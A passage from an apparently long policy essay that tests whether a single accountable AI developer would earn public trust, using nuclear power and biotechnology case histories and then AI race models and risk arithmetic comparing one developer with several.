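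Working for the government had also become a reason for people to distrust an expert. After a debate about radiation, a student said of an expert from a national laboratory, "we can't believe him. He works for the government." Walker and Wellock attribute much of this distrust to the Vietnam War. A state AI developer could similarly lose trust because of a war or scandal unrelated to AI.

Critics of the AEC's double role compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress had another reason to end the double role. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants, and presumably license them faster. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Nuclear development went to a separate agency, which became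 part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Support for nuclear power outlasted the AEC. Flynn, in *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power*, cites a 1975 Harris poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power and 19 percent opposed it. This counts against a strong version of premise 2, that trust in an institution carries over to its technology. If most people had judged nuclear power by the AEC, the agency's decline should have reduced support more. Many people may never have followed the disputes about the AEC.

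### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Confused by their instruments, the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days. Later studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

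A private company ran the plant, and its regulator no longer had any duty to promote nuclear power. Separating regulation from promotion had not been enough to prevent a serious accident. It also did not protect the regulator's reputation, because officials and industry experts contradicted one another about the danger while families were deciding whether to leave. After the accident, one survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favoured it.

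President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report found that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. Operators were poorly trained, and the industry had failed to pass on the lessons of a similar incident at an Ohio plant in 1977. The commission also criticised a widespread belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough. It told the industry to set and police its own standards. It also recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress did not do so.

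### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities had a strong motive to follow the last recommendation, because another accident at any plant might have closed them all. The main study of their response, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this predicament. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects its own members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010.

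INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the roughly 20 people on a team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Some of those on loan came for a single inspection, and they could not work for the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two more on site. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant it should shut down.

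Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot to the other executives, who would suffer if that plant had an accident. At the dinner for all guests, INPO named only the plants that had scored 1.

The utilities also jointly owned an insurer that covered damage to their own plants and charged higher premiums for sites with worse grades. It required them to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and none ever left. This insurance was separate from the Price-Anderson cover for harm to the public.

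INPO's influence still depended partly on the government. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, but the order to close the plant came from the NRC. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

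Nuclear plants improved greatly in these years. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that a year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time, and by the late 2000s they ran more than 90 percent of the time. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

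It is uncertain how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also changing. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* credits the improvement partly to the agency stationing at least two inspectors at every plant site and paying more attention to human error. INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the utilities' own staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The timing is at least consistent with INPO having helped, and the premiums and meetings gave executives clear reasons to act on its advice.

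The improvement didn't restore public support. By 1988, Harris found 30 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear power and 61 percent against, almost the reverse of 1975. INPO showed its grades to executives and insurers but not to the public, so most people couldn't tell which plants were well run. Secrecy probably made the reviews franker, since a utility could admit a fault to its peers without the newspapers reporting it. The public visibility that premise 4 requires may therefore make reviews less frank.

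Public opposition affected new plants more than existing ones. The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980, most of which had received construction permits before Three Mile Island. But New York's state government refused to take part in emergency planning for the $5.5 billion Shoreham plant on Long Island, then took it over and closed it before it entered commercial service. In a 1989 referendum, voters in California closed the Rancho Seco plant, which was already running. Some projects evidently need public support to last. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, partly because of distrust, but also because the country had enough electricity and nuclear plants cost more than many alternatives.

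### Yucca Mountain

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts favour burying it deep underground. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that it would bury waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, before it had studied the geology thoroughly. The state geologist objected, and the AEC dropped the plan in 1972 after the objections proved well founded.

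In January 1983, President Reagan signed a law making the Department of Energy responsible for disposing of spent nuclear fuel. The department was to compare several sites and start collecting the fuel in 1998, while reactor owners paid a fee on the electricity they sold. In December 1987, Congress cut the comparison short and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and few votes in Congress. Many Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada Bill". Distrust of the programme became such a problem that the energy secretary set up a task force on it in 1991.

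Nevada's governor vetoed the site in April 2002. Congress overrode the veto by 306 votes to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, led the Senate majority. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. The government had spent about $15 billion on it. It has also paid reactor owners more than $10 billion in damages and settlements because it never collected their fuel. Taxpayers bore these costs because the government had taken on the risk of failure.

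In January 2012, a federal commission that President Obama had set up to find an alternative recommended giving the task to a new single-purpose organisation with secure access to the fees. It also advised the government to build only where the community and the state agreed. Congress had still not created the organisation a decade later.

### Finland and Sweden

Finnish law requires companies that produce nuclear waste to dispose of it at their own expense. In 1995 the country's two reactor operators founded a joint company, Posiva, to bury their used fuel more than 400 metres underground. Posiva needed a favourable safety assessment from the radiation regulator and the consent of the local council, which had an absolute veto.

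Posiva investigated four places and chose Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant. In a 1999 survey, about 60 percent of residents were willing to accept the repository. The council voted for it by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and parliament agreed by 159 to 3 in May 2001. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015 and applied for permission to operate the repository in 2021.

The Swedish company, SKB, also belongs to the reactor operators. In the 1980s it chose test-drilling sites on its own and met protests in several places. In 1992 it invited municipalities to volunteer instead. Seventy-one percent of voters in Storuman rejected further studies in 1995, as did 54 percent in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both places.

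The final candidates were Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both had nuclear plants. Polls in the late 2000s found roughly three quarters or more of their residents in favour. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009 because its rock was better. The local council approved the plan by 38 votes to 11 in October 2020, the government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

The right to refuse was probably a major cause of these results. SKB failed when it chose sites itself and succeeded after it let municipalities refuse, though its owners and purpose stayed the same. People risk less by letting a company investigate if they can still refuse later. The councils also had help checking the company's claims, since the regulators could reject its plans and Swedish municipalities received money to hire their own experts.

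Familiarity and money helped as well. Many people in Eurajoki and Östhammar worked at the local nuclear plant or knew somebody who did. SKB and its owners promised up to 2 billion kronor for local development. They agreed to give three quarters of it to whichever municipality did not get the repository, which made it harder to call the money a bribe for accepting the waste.

The politics in Finland and Sweden were also simpler than in the United States. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has supported the project, but Nevada has fought it for decades. Neither Nordic country has a state government that could overrule a willing town. People in both also tend to trust national institutions more than Americans do, so the Nordic method might not have worked in Nevada even if Congress had tried it.

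Public support for a nuclear site depends less on who owns it than on whether local leaders wanted it and whether the state has some power to regulate it. The federal Department of Energy opened a repository for military nuclear waste near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in 1999. Local leaders had wanted the project, and the state gained some power to regulate it. A leak closed the site for nearly three years from 2014, but the town continued to support it.

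The Carlsbad project shows that a government can win consent for dangerous work. The Nordic cases better fit a different version of the proposal, in which a company with strict legal duties pays for the work and an independent regulator can stop it. They also fit the rival proposal of private developers under a trusted regulator.

### Fukushima and trust in Japan

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, a private company, owned the plant. Its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the kind of arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States in 1974. A parliamentary investigation concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

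The accident damaged trust in the government and in energy companies generally, as well as in TEPCO. The public relations firm Edelman, which surveys educated and relatively well-off adults, found that the share of Japanese respondents who trusted the government fell from 51 to 25 percent within a year, and the share who trusted energy companies fell from 75 to 29 percent. Pew found that the share of people who wanted Japan to rely less on nuclear power rose from 44 percent in the weeks after the accident to 70 percent a year later. The accident alone doesn't easily explain this later rise. During that year people had learned how the company and the government had behaved, though they had also learned more about the contamination.

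Japan then tried something close to the proposal. The government took majority control of TEPCO in July 2012, and a new, more independent regulator began work that September. TEPCO was still careless under state control. In 2021 the regulator banned it from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures, and did not lift the ban until the end of 2023.

National opinion recovered slowly. In February 2023, 51 percent of respondents to an Asahi Shimbun poll favoured restarting idle reactors and 42 percent were opposed, the first majority in favour since the accident. Electricity prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so support may have grown more because of the benefits of nuclear power than because of trust in anyone who ran it.

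### Limits of the comparison

Nuclear power is easier to control than AI. Weapons-grade material is scarce and hard to make, and nobody can hide a large power station. But a trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy and use anywhere. A local council can also consent to a nuclear waste repository, but it could not consent for everyone an AI model might affect.

INPO would be hard to reproduce too. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted that nuclear plants are few, stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. It warned that oil companies might be less willing to open their sites to rivals, for fear of revealing their technology. AI developers compete directly and have the same worry. A start-up with no operating plants also has less to lose from another company's accident, and Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical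 moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that even in the nuclear industry, several companies planning new types of reactor have been reluctant to join INPO.

Public fear of nuclear power may also have depended more on accidents than on the institutions responsible for it. Most Americans still supported nuclear power just after the AEC's failures, and turned against it after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In a poll the month after Chernobyl, 78 percent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, even though a Soviet state enterprise ran Chernobyl and its reactor was quite unlike American ones. The association with nuclear weapons made people more fearful, and Flynn found the same association in Canada, which has no such weapons. If accidents matter this much, a well-liked developer would gain little lasting acceptance for AI unless it was also better at preventing disasters. Even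 then, people could turn against its work after a disaster at another developer, perhaps in another country.

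## What biotechnology shows

Biotechnology is a better test than nuclear power of how much the type of developer affects public acceptance, because universities, companies, public institutes and non-profits have all altered living things with similar techniques. The type of developer seems to matter less than the proposal assumes. Patients readily accept insulin that companies make with modified bacteria, while a court in the Philippines stopped public institutes from distributing a modified rice meant to prevent blindness. Acceptance was more often associated with visible benefits, and with rules that outsiders helped to set, than with any type of developer.

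### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another scientist warned him that the bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

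In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to appoint advisers to draft safety rules. NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

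About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, bacteria too weak to survive outside them, or both (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Only four or five people voted against the final statement, and the NIH committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

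The pause gave scientists time to write rules and earned them respectful press coverage, but it also alarmed people. Bob Neer, who later helped write local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Cambridge Day that residents took the pause as an admission of guilt. Critics of nuclear power saw the industry's liability cap the same way. The Asilomar agreement did not settle the matter, and several years of hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws followed.

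### The criticism that scientists set the terms

Berg chose who came to Asilomar. All were scientists except 16 journalists and four lawyers, and nobody represented ethics, ecology or public-interest groups, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of people. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

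*Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The remark supports the critics' view that the scientists acted partly to keep control. The scientists' defenders can reply that nobody else knew enough to raise the alarm in 1974, but knowing how bacteria behave does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk a laboratory's neighbours should accept.

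The narrow guest list probably hurt the scientists too. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, regretted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules' drafters had not consulted more experts on infection. Those experts better understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic, and might have recommended looser rules.

The scientists also had a financial interest that few people at Asilomar knew about. In November 1974, while Stanford scientists were asking others to wait, the university applied for a patent on the basic technique. Berg had doubts about the patent but worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford's non-profit status therefore did not remove the profit motive or the temptation to keep quiet about it.

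### The NIH rules

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH both promoted a technology and set its safety rules. But Fredrickson made much more of the process public. He held a hearing in February 1976, which many scientists resented, and issued the rules that June. By 1978 NIH had published more than 4,000 pages of relevant documents, which it placed in about 600 public libraries.

NIH had to defend the rules in court. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Revised rules that took effect in January 1979 relaxed the precautions for many experiments. The health secretary also added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. Berg and several other scientists protested that laymen would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine.

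The rules applied only to researchers with federal money, although some companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them.

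Opposition nonetheless faded. The public hearings may have helped, since critics could no longer say that nobody had consulted the public, but scientists also had better evidence by then. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, and no serious accident followed.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university advertised a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with Harvard, called hearings. In July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The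 city later extended the moratorium.

The city manager then appointed a seven-member review board and rejected the idea of filling it with supporters and opponents of the research. The members included a clerk, a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. They unanimously recommended that the research continue under the NIH rules, with some additions. The city adopted their advice in 1977, banned the most dangerous class of experiment and set up a permanent committee to enforce the rules.

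The board had advantages that the Asilomar meeting lacked. Its members lived near the laboratories and had no careers in the field to protect, and the city could have banned the work altogether. Their approval was therefore better evidence than the scientists' assurances that the risk was acceptable.

Companies came to value the settled rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the city, unlike neighbouring towns, had already settled its debate over the rules. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

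Biogen asked to expand in Cambridge that year, and no residents came to the hearings to object. In June a technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, but the new plant still opened about a year later. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in the city.

Money also helped change people's minds. Cambridge had lost many manufacturing jobs and wanted the tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute to expect a "roast" in public, but said he wanted the company to come. Strict local rules may have eased acceptance in Cambridge, but the industry also grew quickly in California, where companies such as Genentech sought out towns with few rules.

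### Embryo research in the United Kingdom

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. After the initial excitement, the British public became more critical of IVF, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. The treatment left spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists should experiment on them. Some opposed all such research out of respect for human life, while others wanted scientists to study embryos for as long as they could keep them alive.

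In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing body created by law. An American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979. Both groups held meetings and read hundreds of letters from the public, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes. The limit also had a biological basis. At about day 15 the embryo begins to form distinct layers of cells, and by then it can no longer split into twins, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

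The report did not immediately persuade Parliament. In 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Over the next five years, scientists and patients campaigned for the research, and a voluntary body began to license it. In 1990, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it.

The 1990 law created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which opened in 1991. It licenses every IVF clinic and embryo research project, public or private. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair it. A research team must describe its project in detail to get a licence, and may not implant the embryos in a womb. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of London's Francis Crick Institute applied to edit the genes of human embryos, and the HFEA approved the application in 2016.

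Evidence that the system kept public support is mostly indirect. The law has survived several changes of government, and Parliament widened the range of permitted work in 2001, 2008 and 2015. MPs would have had some reason not to widen it if most voters had objected. But few people choose an MP because of embryo research, so these votes are only a rough guide to opinion. IVF also helped many families have children, which would have won it support under almost any regulator.

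The 14-day limit was easy to keep at first, because nobody could grow an embryo for that long. In 2016, two teams reported growing embryos for nearly two weeks and stopping by day 14. Some scientists now want a limit of 28 days. If Parliament agrees, the system will face a harder test, since people who accepted embryo research because of the limit may feel that the government has broken a promise.

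### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Companies developed most of the first GM crops that reached Europe in the 1990s. Many of these crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which could save farmers money but gave shoppers little reason to want them. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* argues that this added to public mistrust.

The crops also arrived at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") and a fatal human brain disease. Patients in several countries had also caught HIV from contaminated blood, and courts convicted some of the officials responsible, as *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts. Both scandals gave people a reason to doubt regulators who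 said a new food was safe, even though neither involved genetic modification.

Shops responded before lawmakers did. Marks & Spencer banned GM ingredients in March 1999, and other British supermarkets soon followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Two of them, Sainsbury's and Safeway, had sold purée made from GM tomatoes since 1996. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well until the controversy grew. At least some shoppers had been willing to buy a company's GM product when they could see how it benefited them.

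The European Union approved no new GM products from October 1998 to May 2004. Several governments imposed this moratorium informally, by blocking approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM food. The EU also set up an independent food safety authority in 2002. The new regulator and stricter rules did not bring back the market for GM food. The EU later authorised more than 60 types of GM crop for import, yet most countries' shops still stocked almost no food labelled as GM, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (2015).

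The share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86 percent in 1999 to 66 percent in 2010, according to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. For 2019, that review gives a figure of 60 percent, while *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* gives 27 percent. The surveys probably asked different questions, so it is unclear how far opposition has fallen since 2010.

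Part of the objection was to the developers. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* mentions a feeling in Europe that the technology served global agribusiness at the expense of family farms. But companies also make most biotechnology medicines, which Europeans accept more readily. Americans bought food made from the same companies' crops. In the 1997 and 1998 survey that James analysed, about three quarters of Americans supported biotechnology in farming and food. Corporate ownership may have made Europeans more hostile, but it cannot have been enough to cause the rejection.

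The purpose of a product also affects opinion. In a survey of 2,016 Norwegians, 68 percent were positive about gene editing in farming for purposes such as reducing pesticide use and crop losses.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice suggests that opposition to GM crops is not mainly opposition to companies. The rice met opposition even though the International Rice Research Institute, a non-profit, and PhilRice, a Philippine government institute, worked on it for two decades. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of the vitamin causes up to 500,000 cases of childhood blindness a year, and half of those children die within 12 months.

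Philippine regulators approved commercial growing of genetically modified rice in 2021. In April 2024 a court revoked the permit after 14 opponents, including Greenpeace, challenged it. The judges cited conflicting scientific views and required the government to submit proof of safety, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The ruling also covered an insect-resistant eggplant from a public university. The lawsuit is weak evidence of what most Filipinos thought, but it shows that a small group can stop a public developer as well as a private one.

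Public ownership also failed to end the technology's association with companies. In 2026, regulators approved another GM rice from the same two institutes, this one enriched with iron and zinc. An officer of MASIPAG, a farmers' network that opposed the rice, warned that corporate-owned crops would replace traditional seeds (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*). People could likewise distrust a public AI laboratory because of the companies that came before it.

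### Mosquito releases by a company and by non-profits

Mosquito projects allow a closer comparison, because a company and two non-profits have released altered mosquitoes to reduce disease. The company, Oxitec, which began in Britain, now releases modified males of a species that spreads dengue. Their female offspring die before they can bite. Oxitec's first releases, on Grand Cayman in 2009 and 2010, became widely known only afterwards, and critics accused it of secrecy.

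In a 2016 vote, a majority across the Florida Keys supported a trial of Oxitec's genetically modified mosquitoes, but about two thirds of voters in Key Haven, the suburb where it was planned, opposed it. Oxitec moved the trial elsewhere in the Keys and began releasing the mosquitoes in 2021, with permission from federal and state regulators and the elected local mosquito board. A company could therefore win consent, though it took Oxitec about a decade.

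The World Mosquito Program, a non-profit owned by Monash University in Australia, has expanded much further and now works in more than a dozen countries. It releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a natural bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. It began in northern Australia in 2011 after long discussions with residents. A later randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, found 77 percent fewer dengue cases in treated areas. Even so, officials in Bali postponed a release in 2023 after public opposition.

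The programme may have succeeded more because of its method than because it is a non-profit. Its mosquitoes are not genetically modified, so it avoids the objections that Oxitec faces, even though *Wolbachia* spreads through the local mosquito population and persists, while Oxitec's modification dies out.

*After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that Target Malaria, a non-profit research project, released about 16,000 genetically modified male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan, a village in Burkina Faso, on 11 August 2025. The males produce almost only male offspring, which don't bite. These mosquitoes had no gene drive, a technique that spreads a gene rapidly through a wild population, but the project hopes to use one eventually.

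Target Malaria had approval from the national biosafety and environmental agencies and an ethics committee, and the villages had agreed. A week later, after a disinformation campaign, the authorities raided and sealed its facilities. The government ended the project, citing a lack of public support, and said it would destroy the remaining mosquitoes, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

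It is hard to know how much public opinion mattered, because Burkina Faso's military government is suspicious of Western organisations and the Gates Foundation supported the project. But non-profit status plainly did not protect the project, and might even have drawn attention to its foreign donors. The consent of people living nearby was not enough either, because a higher level of government did not agree, as at Yucca Mountain.

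### Which features went with acceptance

The most consistent feature of the accepted technologies was a benefit that people had already seen. IVF had produced babies, modified bacteria had produced insulin, and *Wolbachia* had reduced dengue. Golden Rice and Target Malaria promised large benefits but had not yet delivered them. This fits the role of perceived benefit in Siegrist's model, but acceptance also affects perceived benefit, because people can see a technology's benefits only after they have allowed someone to use it.

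Independent regulators have a mixed record. The HFEA had power over every developer from its first day, and no earlier scandal had discredited it. Europe's food safety authority was created after the public had lost trust, and Burkina Faso's biosafety agency could not protect a project it had approved. A regulator seems to help most when it starts work before a crisis and politicians respect its decisions.

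Consultation before a release also helped in some places, particularly where the people consulted could refuse. It mattered who was consulted, too. Target Malaria consulted the villages, but its opponents were organised nationally. It would be even harder to say whose consent was enough for an AI model that people use in many countries.

Differences between the technologies could explain much of this pattern. Bacteria and embryos mostly stay in laboratories, and patients can choose whether to take a drug or have IVF. Villagers cannot avoid mosquitoes released nearby, and shoppers could not avoid GM ingredients without labels or supermarket bans. People may therefore have accepted some technologies because they were free to refuse them, whoever developed them. Job applicants usually cannot refuse an AI system that sorts their CVs, even if a public body developed it.

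## One accountable developer or several in competition

Premise 5 is that one accountable developer carries the risk of AI development better than several competing ones. Competition probably makes it more dangerous, but a rule that binds every developer could remove much of the danger without creating a monopoly. A monopoly would also hold great power, and people who distrusted it could not turn to a rival.

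### The case for one developer

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer without rivals could take the extra time to test.

Having fewer developers also reduces the chance that one of them is reckless. If five laboratories could each release a dangerous model and four decide against it, the fifth can still release it. This can happen even if all five are responsible, because they will estimate the danger differently and the one with the lowest estimate will act. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could let the least cautious developer determine the outcome.

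With a single developer, only one organization's models would need protection from thieves. The developer would also be easy to blame for a disaster, because nobody would need to work out whose model had caused it, and the developer could not claim that competitors had forced it to hurry.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how competition can reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

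1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and shortcuts matter less.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

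A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

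(ε/μ) × *s* × *e* = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls as *n* rises because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
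| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when a shortcut would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and takes almost no precautions if the two are almost level.

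Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. If μ is 10 and *e* is still 1, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. But this happens only when capability matters so much that the danger is already small.

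The result about knowledge depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* allows for luck. In that model, races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, and learning about a rival can raise or lower the danger. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they discover they are close.

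A more basic limitation is that disasters in the race model come only from deliberate shortcuts. In the model, a team with no rivals would have no reason to take any and so would never fail, but a real monopoly could still make mistakes.

### Later models and an experiment

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had left the race, so it might as well try to win.

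That argument supports having fewer firms, but not necessarily only one. The same economists found that a safety-first public project could improve matters while private firms kept competing, partly by encouraging those firms to be more careful. A responsible public developer might therefore be useful even if premise 5 is false.

An experiment gives some evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied.

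The researchers predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent made one, and tended to do so more when they were behind. Because these analyses were unplanned, their findings need to be replicated. Every participant also had an opponent, so the experiment doesn't show how safely people would act without one.

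### A sum for several developers

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent, so one developer's failure makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A monopoly with a 2 percent chance of failure would be almost five times safer than five developers who each had the same chance and failed independently. But developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they may make the same mistakes. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all five would fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one failure would be 2 percent, the same as the monopoly's.

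The truth is probably in between. If each of the five developers had a 1 percent chance of failing on its own, and there were another 1 percent chance that a common flaw made them all fail, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent.

A monopoly is therefore safer only if it does not become much more careless than the developers it replaces. If failures are independent, the monopoly is the worse choice once its own risk exceeds 9.6 percent. In the mixed case the threshold is 5.9 percent, and with perfect correlation any increase in its risk makes it the worse choice.

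Racing might push the risk from each of the five developers above 2 percent, which would favour a monopoly. But a monopoly that trained five risky models at once could be about as dangerous as five developers, because the total risk depends on the number of risky attempts, not the number of organisations.

### Forethought's analysis of a single Western project

Forethought examined what would happen if the West merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. It compared having one project with having several in terms of racing, security and power.

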